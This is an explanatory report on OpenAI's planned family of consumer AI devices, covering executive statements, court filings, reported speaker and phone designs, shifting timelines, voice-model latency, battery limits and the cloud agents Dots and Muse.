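# OpenAI's planned family of devices and the 2026 competition in AI consumer hardware

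## What OpenAI announced in July 2026 and who else builds AI devices

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is developing consumer hardware. Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, confirmed the plan at the end of July 2026 in a video interview with the technology journalist Joanna Stern, describing "a family of devices" for the company's AI models. As of early December 2026, OpenAI has shipped none of them, so public information about them comes from the company's statements, court filings and press reports.

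OpenAI trains large AI models, which people have so far used through the web and apps on other companies' hardware. Its planned products would be AI devices, meaning consumer products whose main interface is an AI model, usually through speech, rather than a screen of apps. The kinds already on sale are smart speakers and smart glasses, and Meta, Amazon, Google and Apple each sell at least one of the two.

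### The interview with Joanna Stern

Hardware took up about a minute and a half of Brockman's conversation with Stern, which ran past 21 minutes, according to the chapter times in Video Highlight's *OpenAI President On Reinventing Computers*. "We are building a family of devices," he told her, and when she asked whether the first one needed a screen, he answered "we'll just have to see," according to T3's *OpenAI's first device could basically be a ChatGPT-powered Echo Show*. He said only that people should expect the devices "soon." In Gangwar's paraphrase (*Not just one*, 2026), he wanted them to be very useful and something people would want in their lives. Brockman would not say whether they would include a speaker, a pen or a pair of earphones.

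Stern asked Brockman about a Bloomberg report from two weeks earlier, which said that OpenAI's first product would be a movable speaker without a screen and that the company planned to unveil it in 2026 and sell it in 2027. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) summarizes that report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is building ‘a family of devices,’ Greg Brockman confirms* (2026), Brockman neither confirmed nor denied it and repeated that OpenAI is building a family of devices. The interview therefore gives no reason to believe the report more or less than before.

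Brockman was more forthcoming about speech. He called voice "a far more natural way to interact with a machine." He also expected people to talk to their computers instead of typing for the "vast majority" of tasks, in the words of a summary by The Verge that the aggregator Fast Feed carried. He was talking about computers in general, though The Next Web reasonably took his claim to be the premise of the hardware. But his answer about the screen leaves room for a device that people mainly talk to and sometimes look at, so OpenAI has not confirmed a speech-only product.

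Brockman had made the same case on July 23, the day OpenAI added its voice model to the ChatGPT desktop app. At a press roundtable, he called clicking and typing "a phase" and predicted that in a couple of years no one would want to do it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman*, saw his point but doubted that voice could fully replace the keyboard, because close editing, code review and detailed instructions are hard to do aloud. Brockman was also promoting a voice product at the time.

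According to T3, Brockman also said OpenAI chose to make several devices rather than one partly because of the chips it is developing, since a range of products is how the company gets value from them. It is hard to know how much weight to give this remark. OpenAI developed Jalapeño, the chip it had announced by then, with Broadcom for data centers, and it had not revealed what hardware the devices would use.

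### How much of it was new

OpenAI announced very little in July 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised staff a "family of devices" at a meeting in May 2025, a recording of which The Wall Street Journal obtained. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Jony Ive are building a new AI device* (2025), Altman spoke of a "third core device" to go beside a MacBook Pro and an iPhone, and of eventually shipping 100 million units faster than any company had shipped that many of a new product. Urwin's *OpenAI Is Building a New Device. Here's What We Know So Far* also uses "family of devices" when describing the stated goal of Altman's partnership with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, and the video in which the two men discuss it.

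Altman repeated the promise in Berlin that September, this time describing a "small family of devices," and warned, "Do not expect anything very soon" (Windows Central, *OpenAI plans a small family of devices to reinvent human-computer interaction*). In November 2025, he and Ive said on stage that they had first prototypes and would release the device in less than two years (Fortune, 2025).

In January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He did not commit to selling it in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). By late February a court filing had put shipping no earlier than February 2027, Urwin notes, whereas the plan in May 2025 had been a first release at the end of 2026. The most recent report, by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman on December 6,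 also said the first device would launch in 2027, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026). Brockman's "soon" is vague enough to fit all of these dates.

Brockman did become more willing to talk in July. In an interview that appeared on July 1, the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz said to him that OpenAI was already working on a device, and Brockman replied, "It certainly has been publicly reported." In the transcript, Kantrowitz (2026), *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz also recalls that Altman had told him of multiple devices the previous December. The July statement put a second senior executive on record behind a plan that Altman had described 14 months earlier, but added no product, price or date.

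### io, LoveFrom and the hardware group

OpenAI had never made a physical product when it announced on May 21, 2025 that it would acquire the hardware startup io. Ive had founded io a year earlier with three colleagues from Apple, Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. The price was almost $6.5 billion, all in OpenAI stock, and about 55 engineers and designers joined OpenAI, according to Nusca (2025), in *OpenAI sees visions of Jony Ive*. That is more than $100 million per person. io had no product on the market, so OpenAI was paying for a team and a connection to Ive.

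Ive himself did not join OpenAI, and neither did LoveFrom, the design firm he started after leaving Apple and still runs. *A letter from Sam & Jony* (Altman and Ive, 2025) announced that Ive and LoveFrom would have "deep design and creative responsibilities across OpenAI." An update on July 9, 2025, when the io team formally merged into the company, repeated that both "remain independent." Their responsibilities include the look of OpenAI's software as well as its hardware.

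*Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) describes how the work was divided a year later. The io team had become OpenAI's hardware group, with Tan as chief hardware officer, and had grown to more than 400 people, all OpenAI employees. The group works from io's original building in Jackson Square, across San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters. LoveFrom designs the products and sets their style. It has 50 to 60 employees in the city and has also designed an electric car for Ferrari. Ive leads the project but is not on OpenAI's payroll.

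Forlini and Herrera see some inefficiency in this arrangement and a risk of clashing visions. It also leaves OpenAI owning the engineering but depending on an outside firm for the design, the part of the project that has drawn the most attention. The purchase did not include factories, so OpenAI still has to build a manufacturing system from scratch while Apple sues it over hardware trade secrets. Brockman says OpenAI has "no interest" in such secrets.

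### Operating systems, assistants and agents

Altman argued for new hardware on OpenAI's podcast, saying that present computers were "designed for a world without AI" (Fortune, 2026).

A phone's operating system is the software that runs its other programs and controls what each can access, such as the microphone or the address book. Apple makes iOS for the iPhone, and Google makes Android, which most other phone manufacturers use. Both companies are platform owners, meaning that each controls an operating system and its app store, and so sets the rules for other companies' apps, including ChatGPT.

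It is also an assistant, the general term for software that a person talks to, as are Amazon's Alexa+, Google's Gemini and Apple's Siri. An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks over time, using a browser, accounts and other apps on the user's behalf. Brockman gave Kantrowitz the example of a member of OpenAI's communications team who was organizing an event and handed the arrangements to an agent. The agent can search her inbox for attendees, work out whose dietary needs are missing and draft emails to those guests. Depending on the permissions she has granted, it then asks before sending the drafts, leaves the sending to her, or sends them itself. It also drew up the seating chart.

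An assistant that only answers questions can work inside a single app, but the event agent is useful only to the extent that it can access the mail, the calendar and whatever else the task involves. Kantrowitz suggested that this would make OpenAI "effectively an operating system," with people reaching all their other apps through ChatGPT. Brockman partly accepted the comparison but called the operating system "almost something from a different time." He preferred to think of a coworker with their own computer and some delegated access to yours. On a phone, however, that access depends on the platform owner as well as the user.

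### Where the five companies start

OpenAI is entering a market where its rivals already sell products. Meta has gone furthest with glasses. After several Ray-Ban and Oakley models, it began selling glasses under its own brand, starting at $299, with a new in-house assistant (Sims, *Meta just launched its own-branded smart glasses for $299*). They run on Muse Spark, a model that The Daily Upside's *With Cheaper Smart Glasses, Meta’s Playing to Win in Wearable AI* describes as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A pair with a built-in display went on sale in American shops in autumn 2025, according to Meta (2025). In the home, an OpenAI speaker would have to displace Amazon's Alexa devices, Google Home and Apple's HomePod.

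The table compares the five companies on three assets. "Leading" is a judgment about the strongest models available to the public in December 2026, and the last column lists only the main products.

| Company | Own leading model | Own phone operating system | AI devices on sale, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | None |
| Meta | Own model, Muse Spark, behind the leaders | No | Smart glasses under the Meta, Ray-Ban and Oakley names |
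| Amazon | Own models, none among the leaders | No | Echo speakers and displays with Alexa |
| Google | Yes, Gemini | Yes, Android | Google Home speakers |
| Apple | Own models, none among the leaders | Yes, iOS | HomePod speakers with Siri |

Only Google has all three. Apple has a phone and a speaker but not a leading model. Meta and Amazon have no phone platform, so like OpenAI they rely on Apple's and Google's, but they do have devices that people use at home or wear on their faces. OpenAI has a leading model but, for now, nothing else in the table.

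ChatGPT has about a billion users, and OpenAI reached them without making any hardware, which is the main reason to doubt that it needs to start. The Daily Upside observes that people have so far preferred to use AI on devices they already own. The best-known attempt to sell them something else, a $700 pin from the startup Humane that clipped onto a shirt, failed after the company had raised $241 million.

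Brockman has played down the importance of the device. When Kantrowitz pointed out that Apple's new Siri would sit on top of all the apps on an iPhone while ChatGPT would be just one of them, Brockman said he expected competition but thought that what the models can do would matter more than distribution. Later in the conversation, he appears to have said that people without a special device would not be "out of the game," since a device is only an interface to the AI, much as a phone is an interface to its owner. The attribution is uncertain because the transcript runs question and answer together at this point.

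Forlini and Herrera argue the opposite. OpenAI is no longer the undisputed leader in language models, and in their view hardware would give people a reason to stay with its models even when a rival's are as good, and would keep competitors from cutting off its access to those people. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told them that OpenAI is being forced into hardware because it "gives them more control over the user experience." The two positions cannot both be entirely right. A company with a leading model and a billion users has little to gain from making speakers if capability decides which assistant people use. But if access decides it, the platform owners have an advantage over OpenAI that a better model will not overcome. ChatGPT already runs on nearly every phone, so the remaining question is what owning the device would add.

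## The devices OpenAI is reported to be building

OpenAI has not described any of its planned devices in detail. Most of the public information about them comes from Bloomberg, The Information and Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who studies electronics supply chains. They describe a speaker that would come first, a phone that would come next, and several other products that OpenAI may never release.

### How good the evidence is

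The claims vary in reliability. Some come from OpenAI's public statements, some from its statements to a court, and some from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters or analysts.

OpenAI's public statements describe how the device should make people feel more than how it is designed, and they could apply to a lamp as well as a speaker. Altman says the device will be as revolutionary as the iPhone but will bring people calm instead of stress, according to Fortune. He also says its simplicity will shock them, according to Axios. Fortune (2025) reported that he called a prototype "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen" in a video that is no longer online.

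Court filings from a trademark lawsuit are more specific. iyO, an audio startup planning a $999 device for the ear, sued OpenAI in June 2025 over the name io. To show that the two companies' products would not compete, OpenAI submitted a declaration from Tang Tan that its product was "not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device," though he added that the design was not final. In February 2026 Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, told the court that the company had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials.

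Witnesses sign such declarations under penalty of perjury, so they deserve more trust than an interview or a leak, but they are most reliable about the day of signing. Welinder also declared that OpenAI had decided not to use the name "io" for any AI hardware. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Trina Thompson found that this did not guarantee that OpenAI would avoid the name. She granted the injunction, which restrains OpenAI during the lawsuit. Tan's statement about an unfinished design calls for similar caution.

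Nearly all the physical details come from unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the project these people have seen, or how recently. Many outlets have repeated Bloomberg's reports without independently confirming them. When the speaker story broke in July, OpenAI had not announced the device and did not respond to requests for more information, according to BGR's *OpenAI's First Device Might Have Been Revealed*. Kuo's reports belong in the same category of evidence, since no company statement or court filing supports them.

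### The speaker

The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's first product could be a camera-equipped smart speaker that would learn about its users and surroundings (summarized in MacRumors, *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera*, 2026). According to Built In, the speaker would identify objects in the room and might also recognize faces, letting people authorize payments much as they do with Apple's Face ID.

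Bloomberg's first report followed on July 14 and drew on people familiar with the project. According to Constantin's (2026) summary, *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, the device has no screen, and a rechargeable battery lets its owner carry it from room to room. Some of its parts move on their own to make it seem alive. It would control smart-home appliances, play media, answer questions and respond to messages, and it would use emails and other personal information to learn about its owner. People inside OpenAI call it a computer rather than a speaker.

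On August 6, Bloomberg reported that the speaker is shaped like a doughnut, is the size of a hockey puck (about three inches across) and will likely sell for $300 to $400. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026), it has a metal body, lights that come on when it is listening, and moving parts that show when it is responding. Android Authority adds that a person could carry it in one hand. Eight days before Bloomberg's report, *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* (张, 2026) had put the price at $200 to $300, the same range as in MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices*. Either OpenAI had not settled the price or the sources disagreed about it.

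The lack of a screen is the best-supported of these features, because OpenAI's February court filing described an early prototype as a screenless device that would sit on a desk and work alongside a phone and a laptop, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops ‘io’ Branding for Planned AI Hardware*. However, a desk device is not quite the same as a speaker that people carry around the house, and Brockman declined in July to rule out a screen. Two news organizations have reported the camera, and the lens maker Sunny Optical has reportedly won component orders for two OpenAI devices, probably for camera modules. Only Bloomberg has reported the doughnut shape, the size and the higher price.

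On August 5, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss Apple's trade-secrets lawsuit, saying it was building "something entirely new and different from anything at Apple," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026). Apple already sells a speaker, so if Bloomberg is right that OpenAI's device is one too, "entirely new" can describe how the product works but not its category. The phrase also served OpenAI's defense and reveals little about the design.

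In a December 6 Bloomberg report on the device's software, Gurman wrote that OpenAI had designed the device around ChatGPT Dots, its personal agent, and compared the concept to Meta's Muse Charm. According to IT之家, Dots can work with a user's email and calendar and shop for them if they give permission. Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın geliştirdiği yeni cihaz, yapay zeka ajanı Dots'u merkeze alabilir* (2026) presents the role of Dots as a claim rather than a confirmed fact. The claim fits the July account, in which the speaker responds to messages and reads emails. If it is right, OpenAI is planning a household terminal for an agent that works mostly through online accounts and could reach a person's mail without going through their phone's operating system.

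### The phone

Kuo first described an OpenAI phone on April 27, 2026. He called it an "AI agent phone," with a continuous interface that keeps track of the user's situation in place of separate apps. He argued that only a phone captures a person's full state in real time, including location, activity and communications, and that OpenAI could offer a complete agent service only by controlling both the hardware and the operating system. 张 notes that Altman posted the same day that it was time to rethink how operating systems and user interfaces are designed. The post is consistent with plans for a phone but does not confirm them.

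Kuo initially named both MediaTek and Qualcomm as possible chip suppliers but later thought MediaTek would probably be the only one. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Axios in January that "we've been working with" OpenAI, but would not say whether its first device contained a Qualcomm chip.

The phone in Kuo's reports would use a customized version of MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 processor. Two AI processors would handle vision and language at the same time. The most prominent specification is an improved image signal processor, which turns raw camera data into usable images. Phone makers usually improve this component to produce better photographs, but here it would help the assistant understand the user's surroundings.

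Two Chinese reports in November named a different assembler and a later date. 王 (2026), in *OpenAI将进军手机市场 产品最快2027年有望上市*, wrote for the financial news service Cailian Press that the phone could go on sale at the end of 2027 or in 2028. 王's source, one person in the consumer electronics supply chain, also said that FIH, a subsidiary of the iPhone assembler Foxconn, had won an order to assemble the phones. Securities Times also reported the order, citing supply chain sources, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*. Neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has confirmed it.

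These reports agree with Kuo that a phone is in development, but they do not fit the rest of his account well. He had named Luxshare as the exclusive manufacturer, while the November reports name a different company and describe Luxshare as a component supplier. Kuo had also moved his forecast for mass production from 2028 to the first half of 2027, citing OpenAI's planned stock market listing and growing competition. A 2028 sale date would undo most of that change and cast doubt on his estimate of about 30 million phones shipped across 2027 and 2028, which assumed that development would stay on track.

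No report has established which operating system the phone would run. Keverenge considers a customized Android the natural starting point because so many apps exist for it. A new system would give OpenAI more freedom, but the company would have to persuade developers and buyers to adopt it.

Bloomberg, in a vaguer account of the family than Kuo's, reports that OpenAI hopes eventually to make a device that could replace today's smartphones but might not itself be a phone. Under Altman's earlier idea of a "third core device", people would keep their existing phones. A phone from OpenAI would therefore be either a separate product from that device or a change of plan.

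### The lamp, glasses, earbuds and pin

There is less evidence for the other products. In its February report, The Information said that OpenAI was developing a smart lamp and considering glasses. OpenAI had made prototypes of the lamp, but it was unclear whether the company would ever sell it, and the glasses would probably not arrive until 2028, according to Built In. MacRumors says that the lamp, the glasses and possible earbuds are further off than the speaker and the phone, and that OpenAI could cancel some of them.

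None of these reports explains why OpenAI would make a lamp. One plausible advantage is that a lamp is already plugged in and sits on the desk, where a camera could capture a person's work from above. Glasses leave the wearer's hands free and put the camera at eye level, so the assistant gets roughly the wearer's view. But they have to be light and good-looking enough to wear all day, and many people need prescription lenses. Amon expects glasses to become the largest category of AI device by volume and told Axios that about 10 million AI-equipped pairs were already shipping each year. Qualcomm hopes to supply most of the chips, so he has an interest in the forecast. If the 2028 date holds, OpenAI would enter this category years after Meta.

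Reports of earbuds code-named Sweetpea appeared in January 2026, according to TechSpot. OpenAI has since told the court in the iyO case that its "first hardware product will not be an in-ear device," though it could still make earbuds later. Their likely advantage is privacy, since the wearer could hear an answer on a train without anyone else hearing it. Unless they also had cameras, the assistant could not see what the wearer was looking at.

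The pin has the weakest support. TechPlugged's *OpenAI Working on Multiple ChatGPT-Powered AI Devices* lists a handheld voice recorder and a wearable pin that could answer questions and possibly record voice memos, but attributes both only to unspecified leaks and reports. In January, Lehane declined to say whether the first device was a pin or an earpiece, which is not evidence for either. Tan's declaration that the device was not a wearable counts against a pin as the first product. A pin could take a camera and microphone outdoors without covering the wearer's face, but Humane's pin failed, which gives OpenAI little reason to start with one. Gangwar mentions reports of a pen instead, which would be consistent with Tan's declaration.

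### How the timetable moved

Some of the dates below are for a public unveiling and others are for the start of sales. For the phone, some are for the start of mass production. All the statements were made in 2026.

| Month | Claim | Made by | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | First device "on track" for an unveiling in the second half of 2026 | Chris Lehane | OpenAI statement |
| February | First device will not ship before the end of February 2027 | OpenAI, in the iyO case | Court filing |
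| February | Speaker on sale in early 2027 | The Information | Unnamed sources |
| April | Phone in mass production in 2028 | Kuo | Unnamed sources |
| May | Phone in mass production as early as the first half of 2027 | Kuo | Unnamed sources |
| July | Unveiling of the speaker in 2026, sale in 2027 | Bloomberg | Unnamed sources |
| August | Speaker on sale in 2027 | Bloomberg | Unnamed sources |
| November | Phone on sale at the end of 2027 or in 2028 | Cailian Press | Unnamed sources |
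| December | First device on sale in 2027 | Bloomberg | Unnamed sources |

Only the February filing clearly records a delay from OpenAI's original goal, as MacRumors (2026) pointed out. The filing gives only an earliest date, and OpenAI had a reason to stress how far away the product was because it was asking the court to postpone an injunction hearing from April 2026 to January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026). Reports since then have changed from "early 2027" to simply 2027, which may reflect a further delay or only less precise sources. Apple's lawsuit adds to the uncertainty, and SiliconANGLE (2026) could not tell in August how it would affect the hardware plans.

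OpenAI does not appear to have held the unveiling that Lehane spoke of in January. Articles on December 7 and 8 still relied on leaks for the device's most basic features, which would make little sense if the company had already shown it. OpenAI could still meet Lehane's timeline, which runs to the end of December and which he called "most likely" but did not promise.

OpenAI has sold one piece of hardware, Codex Micro, a $230 keypad for controlling its coding agent. The keypad reached customers in July, the day after Bloomberg's first report on the speaker. OpenAI made it with the keyboard company Work Louder, and Constantin classes it as an accessory for developers. It is not an AI device and has little bearing on whether OpenAI can make one. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also announced a humanoid robot for 2027, which would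 be different from the household and personal products that Bloomberg and Kuo describe.

### Why a speaker might come first

The reports do not explain why OpenAI would begin with a speaker, but some practical reasons can be inferred from the form of the product. A home speaker is always near a power outlet, so even if it has a battery, it does not have to last all day on a charge. Nobody has to wear it, so OpenAI avoids the problems of weight, fit and fashion. It can use the household's Wi-Fi and needs no contract with a mobile carrier. People can also buy a speaker and keep their iPhone, whereas a new phone would have to run the apps they already depend on.

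The form may also suit an agent. Richard Ho, a hardware executive at OpenAI, has argued that phones were not designed for agents because people open an app, do one thing and close it. 张 observes that a speaker without a screen removes those steps, but adds that most screenless speakers of the past decade ended up as alarm clocks and weather announcers. They responded only when someone spoke. A camera would let the assistant detect what is happening in the room, though the owner would have to accept being watched at home. Moving parts would give the assistant a way to take the initiative.

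Kuo's argument for the phone is also a reason not to stop at the speaker. The speaker is probably the easiest of these products to bring to market, but it would collect little information about what its owner does outside the house, except through their online accounts. A phone would give an agent far more information.

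## How a voice-first device handles a request

Suppose someone cooking dinner says to a speaker on the counter, "Find a plumber who can come on Thursday, and book it." The speaker has to detect that it is being addressed, separate the voice from the noise of the extractor fan, and send the sound to a data center, where a model produces a reply. An agent on another computer then makes the booking, perhaps half an hour after the conversation ends. OpenAI has not explained how its planned speaker would divide up this work, but it has published a good deal about ChatGPT's voice system and about Dots, the agent that Bloomberg expects the device to use.

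### What the device does itself

Most smart speakers wait for a wake word, such as "Alexa." A small program keeps comparing the last second or so of sound with that word and discards the sound if it does not match. This takes so little computing that a low-power chip can do it all day. Smart glasses often have a button or a touch-sensitive frame as well. Touch causes fewer false starts but needs a free hand, which someone who is cooking may not have. A device could also listen continuously and use a model to detect which remarks call for a response. The assistant could then offer help unprompted, but the device would use much more power and leave people with much less privacy.

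Once active, the device cleans up the sound. If it has several microphones, it can calculate a voice's direction, because the sound reaches some of them sooner than others. On a speaker three inches across, the size Bloomberg reports for OpenAI's, sound from one side reaches the far edge about 0.2 milliseconds after the near edge. In a technique called beamforming, the software shifts the signals to cancel that difference and adds them together, which makes the cook's voice louder relative to the fan.

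A speaker also has to remove its own sound from what the microphones pick up. It can do this fairly well because it has an exact copy of what it is playing. Any remaining echo can register as a person interrupting, which is a bigger problem for an assistant that listens while it talks. If OpenAI's speaker has moving parts, as Bloomberg reports, their motors would add another noise to filter out.

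The device then compresses the audio and streams it to the company's servers. It could handle more requests locally, especially simple ones such as setting a timer, but its memory limits the size of the model it can run. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model, has 31 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Stored at four bits each, they take up 15.5 gigabytes, more than the memory of most phones. A smaller model would fit, but it would be worse at requests such as finding a plumber.

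### A chain of models, or one

The original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). A speech recognition model turned the sound into text, a language model wrote an answer, and a speech synthesis model read it aloud. This design, which is still common, lets developers replace any one part, use the strongest available text model, and easily inspect the text passed between stages. But each stage adds delay, and a transcript leaves out tone and pacing, such as whether a speaker said "Thursday's fine" enthusiastically or grudgingly.

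ChatGPT's next system, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that took in and produced sound. It preserved tone of voice and answered faster, but it still worked in turns. A small separate program, the turn detector, estimated from silence when the person had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the assistant cuts the person off if this estimate comes too soon and replies sluggishly if it comes too late. If the cook says "find a plumber who can come on" and stops to look at the calendar, the assistant may start talking about plumbers in general.

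GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on July 8, 2026, is "full-duplex," a term that *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* traces to telecom engineering, where it means sending and receiving at the same time. The model takes in sound continuously, even while speaking, with no turn detector in its audio path. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, wait, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" without taking over the conversation, and the cook can change Thursday to Friday halfway through its answer.

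### How GPT-Live works

GPT-Live hands difficult questions to a stronger model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. The stronger model searches or reasons in the background while the voice model keeps talking. To save time, the server starts the stronger model at the beginning of the session and loads the conversation into it before a hard question comes up. Audio travels on a separate path from this background work, so a slow search doesn't interrupt the speech. In the version for outside developers, the background model can come from another company, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

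A long conversation eventually contains more text and sound than the model can take into account. Shortening the history takes time, which would normally cause an awkward silence. According to Uberti and Malkani, OpenAI keeps the original copy of the model talking while a second copy loads the shortened history, then switches to the second copy once it is ready. This would be useful in a kitchen, where a conversation may continue on and off through an hour of cooking.

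OpenAI also shortened the start of each session. WebRTC, the usual protocol for live audio on the web, needs six round trips between the device and the server before media can flow, and OpenAI's modified version needs one. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, setup time falls from 300 milliseconds to 50. A smart speaker would benefit more often than the phone app because it might open a new session every time it detects its wake word, while someone using the app may open one session and talk for ten minutes.

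Most of the evidence that GPT-Live is better comes from OpenAI. In its tests, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode after conversations of five to ten minutes. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Live scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier voice model, on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how models handle pauses and interruptions. Agora, which sells live-audio technology, ran its own comparison and counted one false interruption by GPT-Live in 60 probes, against 22 for Advanced Voice Mode.

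Rivals are about as good, however. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranks GPT-Live-1 fourth, with 97.3% on its version of Full Duplex Bench, behind StepAudio 3 Realtime (98.9%), LingX-Live-1 and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus. With the top systems this close, smooth turn-taking would not set an OpenAI speaker apart for long.

Uberti and Malkani expect the architecture to let voice "span more devices, apps, and modalities," but they do not mention OpenAI's own hardware. GPT-Live did not support video at launch, although OpenAI was working on it. A speaker with a camera, like the one The Information described, would need that support or a separate vision system.

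### How long the cook waits

In conversation, people typically reply after about 200 milliseconds. *I Tested 6 Gemini Models for Voice AI Latency*, a post by the developer Karim G., gives that figure and adds that a reply starts to feel sluggish after 500 milliseconds. People can answer this quickly because they begin preparing their reply before the other person has finished.

The table estimates the wait, in milliseconds, between the cook's last word and the first sound of an answer. The figures for the two language models come from gmagazine, a minor source that compiles other people's tests. The figure for the single model comes from Artificial Analysis, and the other figures are assumptions.

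| Step | Chain with Gemma 4 31B | Chain with GPT-5.5 | Single model, Gemini 4 Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, there and back (assumed) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Establishing that the person has finished (assumed) | 500 | 500 | 0 to 500 |
| Model's response (measured) | 354 | 1,404 | 390 |
| Start of speech synthesis (assumed) | 100 | 100 | Included in the response |
| Total | 1,054 | 2,104 | 490 to 990 |

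By this estimate, the chains take about five to ten times as long as a person would. The single model takes two and a half to five times as long, depending on whether it has to wait for a silence before it starts.

Measurements of complete chains vary even more widely. StreamingMeme's *Sub-second voice loops hinge on LLM and TTS latency* summarizes a comparison of more than 30 model combinations, the fastest of which produced its first sound in 730 to 750 milliseconds. Agora measured about five seconds a turn for ChatGPT's original chain. A well-built chain can therefore be faster than a single model that waits for silence.

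The table leaves out GPT-Live because OpenAI published no latency figures for it at launch. In Agora's test, GPT-Live's median reply came only 205 milliseconds sooner than Advanced Voice Mode's, which is about the length of a human pause. The drop in false interruptions was a much larger improvement, so GPT-Live's main advance seems to be in judging when to speak.

Artificial Analysis lists one model, Raon SpeechChat, that starts to speak after 40 milliseconds. Even with the 100 milliseconds for the network added, that would be faster than a person. Answering both quickly and well is harder. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, OpenAI's earlier GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds at its lowest reasoning effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort, which gave its best reasoning scores. GPT-Live avoids some of this trade-off by talking while another model works on the answer,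 though Uberti and Malkani concede that it "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response."

People seem to prefer faster voice systems. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared several using Elo ratings, which rank competitors by the results of head-to-head contests. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 1,046 at a delay of 0.96 seconds, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 914 at 1.14 seconds, and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scored 699 at 1.54 seconds. The models also differ in other ways, so delay may explain only part of the gap.

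### Battery and heat

Glasses and pins have to run on a small battery all day. The number of hours a battery lasts is its energy in watt-hours divided by the power the device draws in watts. A battery small enough for the arm of a pair of glasses might hold 0.6 watt-hours. Running a camera, compressing the video and sending it over Wi-Fi takes roughly 1 watt. These are round figures for illustration, not measurements of a particular product:

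0.6 watt-hours ÷ 1 watt = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes.

Streaming video at 1 watt for a 16-hour day would take 16 watt-hours. A good lithium-ion cell typically stores 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so the battery would weigh 64 grams, more than most complete pairs of glasses. Running the AI model in the cloud would not make the battery smaller, because the 1 watt covers only capturing and sending the video.

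Sound uses much less power than video. If the microphones, compression and a Bluetooth link to a phone draw 0.05 watts, the same battery lasts 12 hours. Designers can also run the camera only when the assistant needs it. Two seconds of video every minute would average about 0.033 watts, but the assistant would have no video of the other 58 seconds. Giving an assistant continuous video of what the wearer sees is therefore a long way off in glasses of normal weight, unless the wearer also carries a battery in a pocket.

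Heat sets a separate limit. Nearly all the power a device uses ends up as heat, and glasses release much of it next to the wearer's temple. A device that gets too warm has to slow its processor or stop recording, and a bigger battery would only prolong the heating. Heat is less of a problem for a speaker because nobody wears it, and the metal body reported by Bloomberg would help carry the heat away.

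### Dots and Muse work on computers in the cloud

To book the plumber, the assistant has to compare websites, fill in a form and perhaps wait for someone to confirm the time. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for such tasks, in the United States on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI launched Dots on September 29. Both run on virtual machines in their companies' data centers. A virtual machine is a walled-off share of a server that works like a separate computer. *From model to agent*, by Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, explains that a model needs one, for example, to keep intermediate files and reach the network safely.

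Muse can open a browser on its machine, fill out forms and negotiate on its owner's behalf, according to Meta (2026). It keeps working after the owner closes the app, and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the owner. Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them, and it can pay with a card number that works only once. If the cook had asked Muse for a plumber, it would have looked for one who was free on Thursday and checked with the cook before paying a deposit.

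Dots work in a similar way. They run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). Any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review. When a Dot has no task, it looks for ways to be useful, but during that time it can only read from the connected apps. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval to send it.

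People can already call a Dot by voice in ChatGPT, so a speaker would only have to offer another way to place the call. Most of the work happens elsewhere, so even a device with a weak processor can be used for long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The speaker would be needed only for the few seconds in which the user makes the request, and for a few more when the agent has a question or a result.

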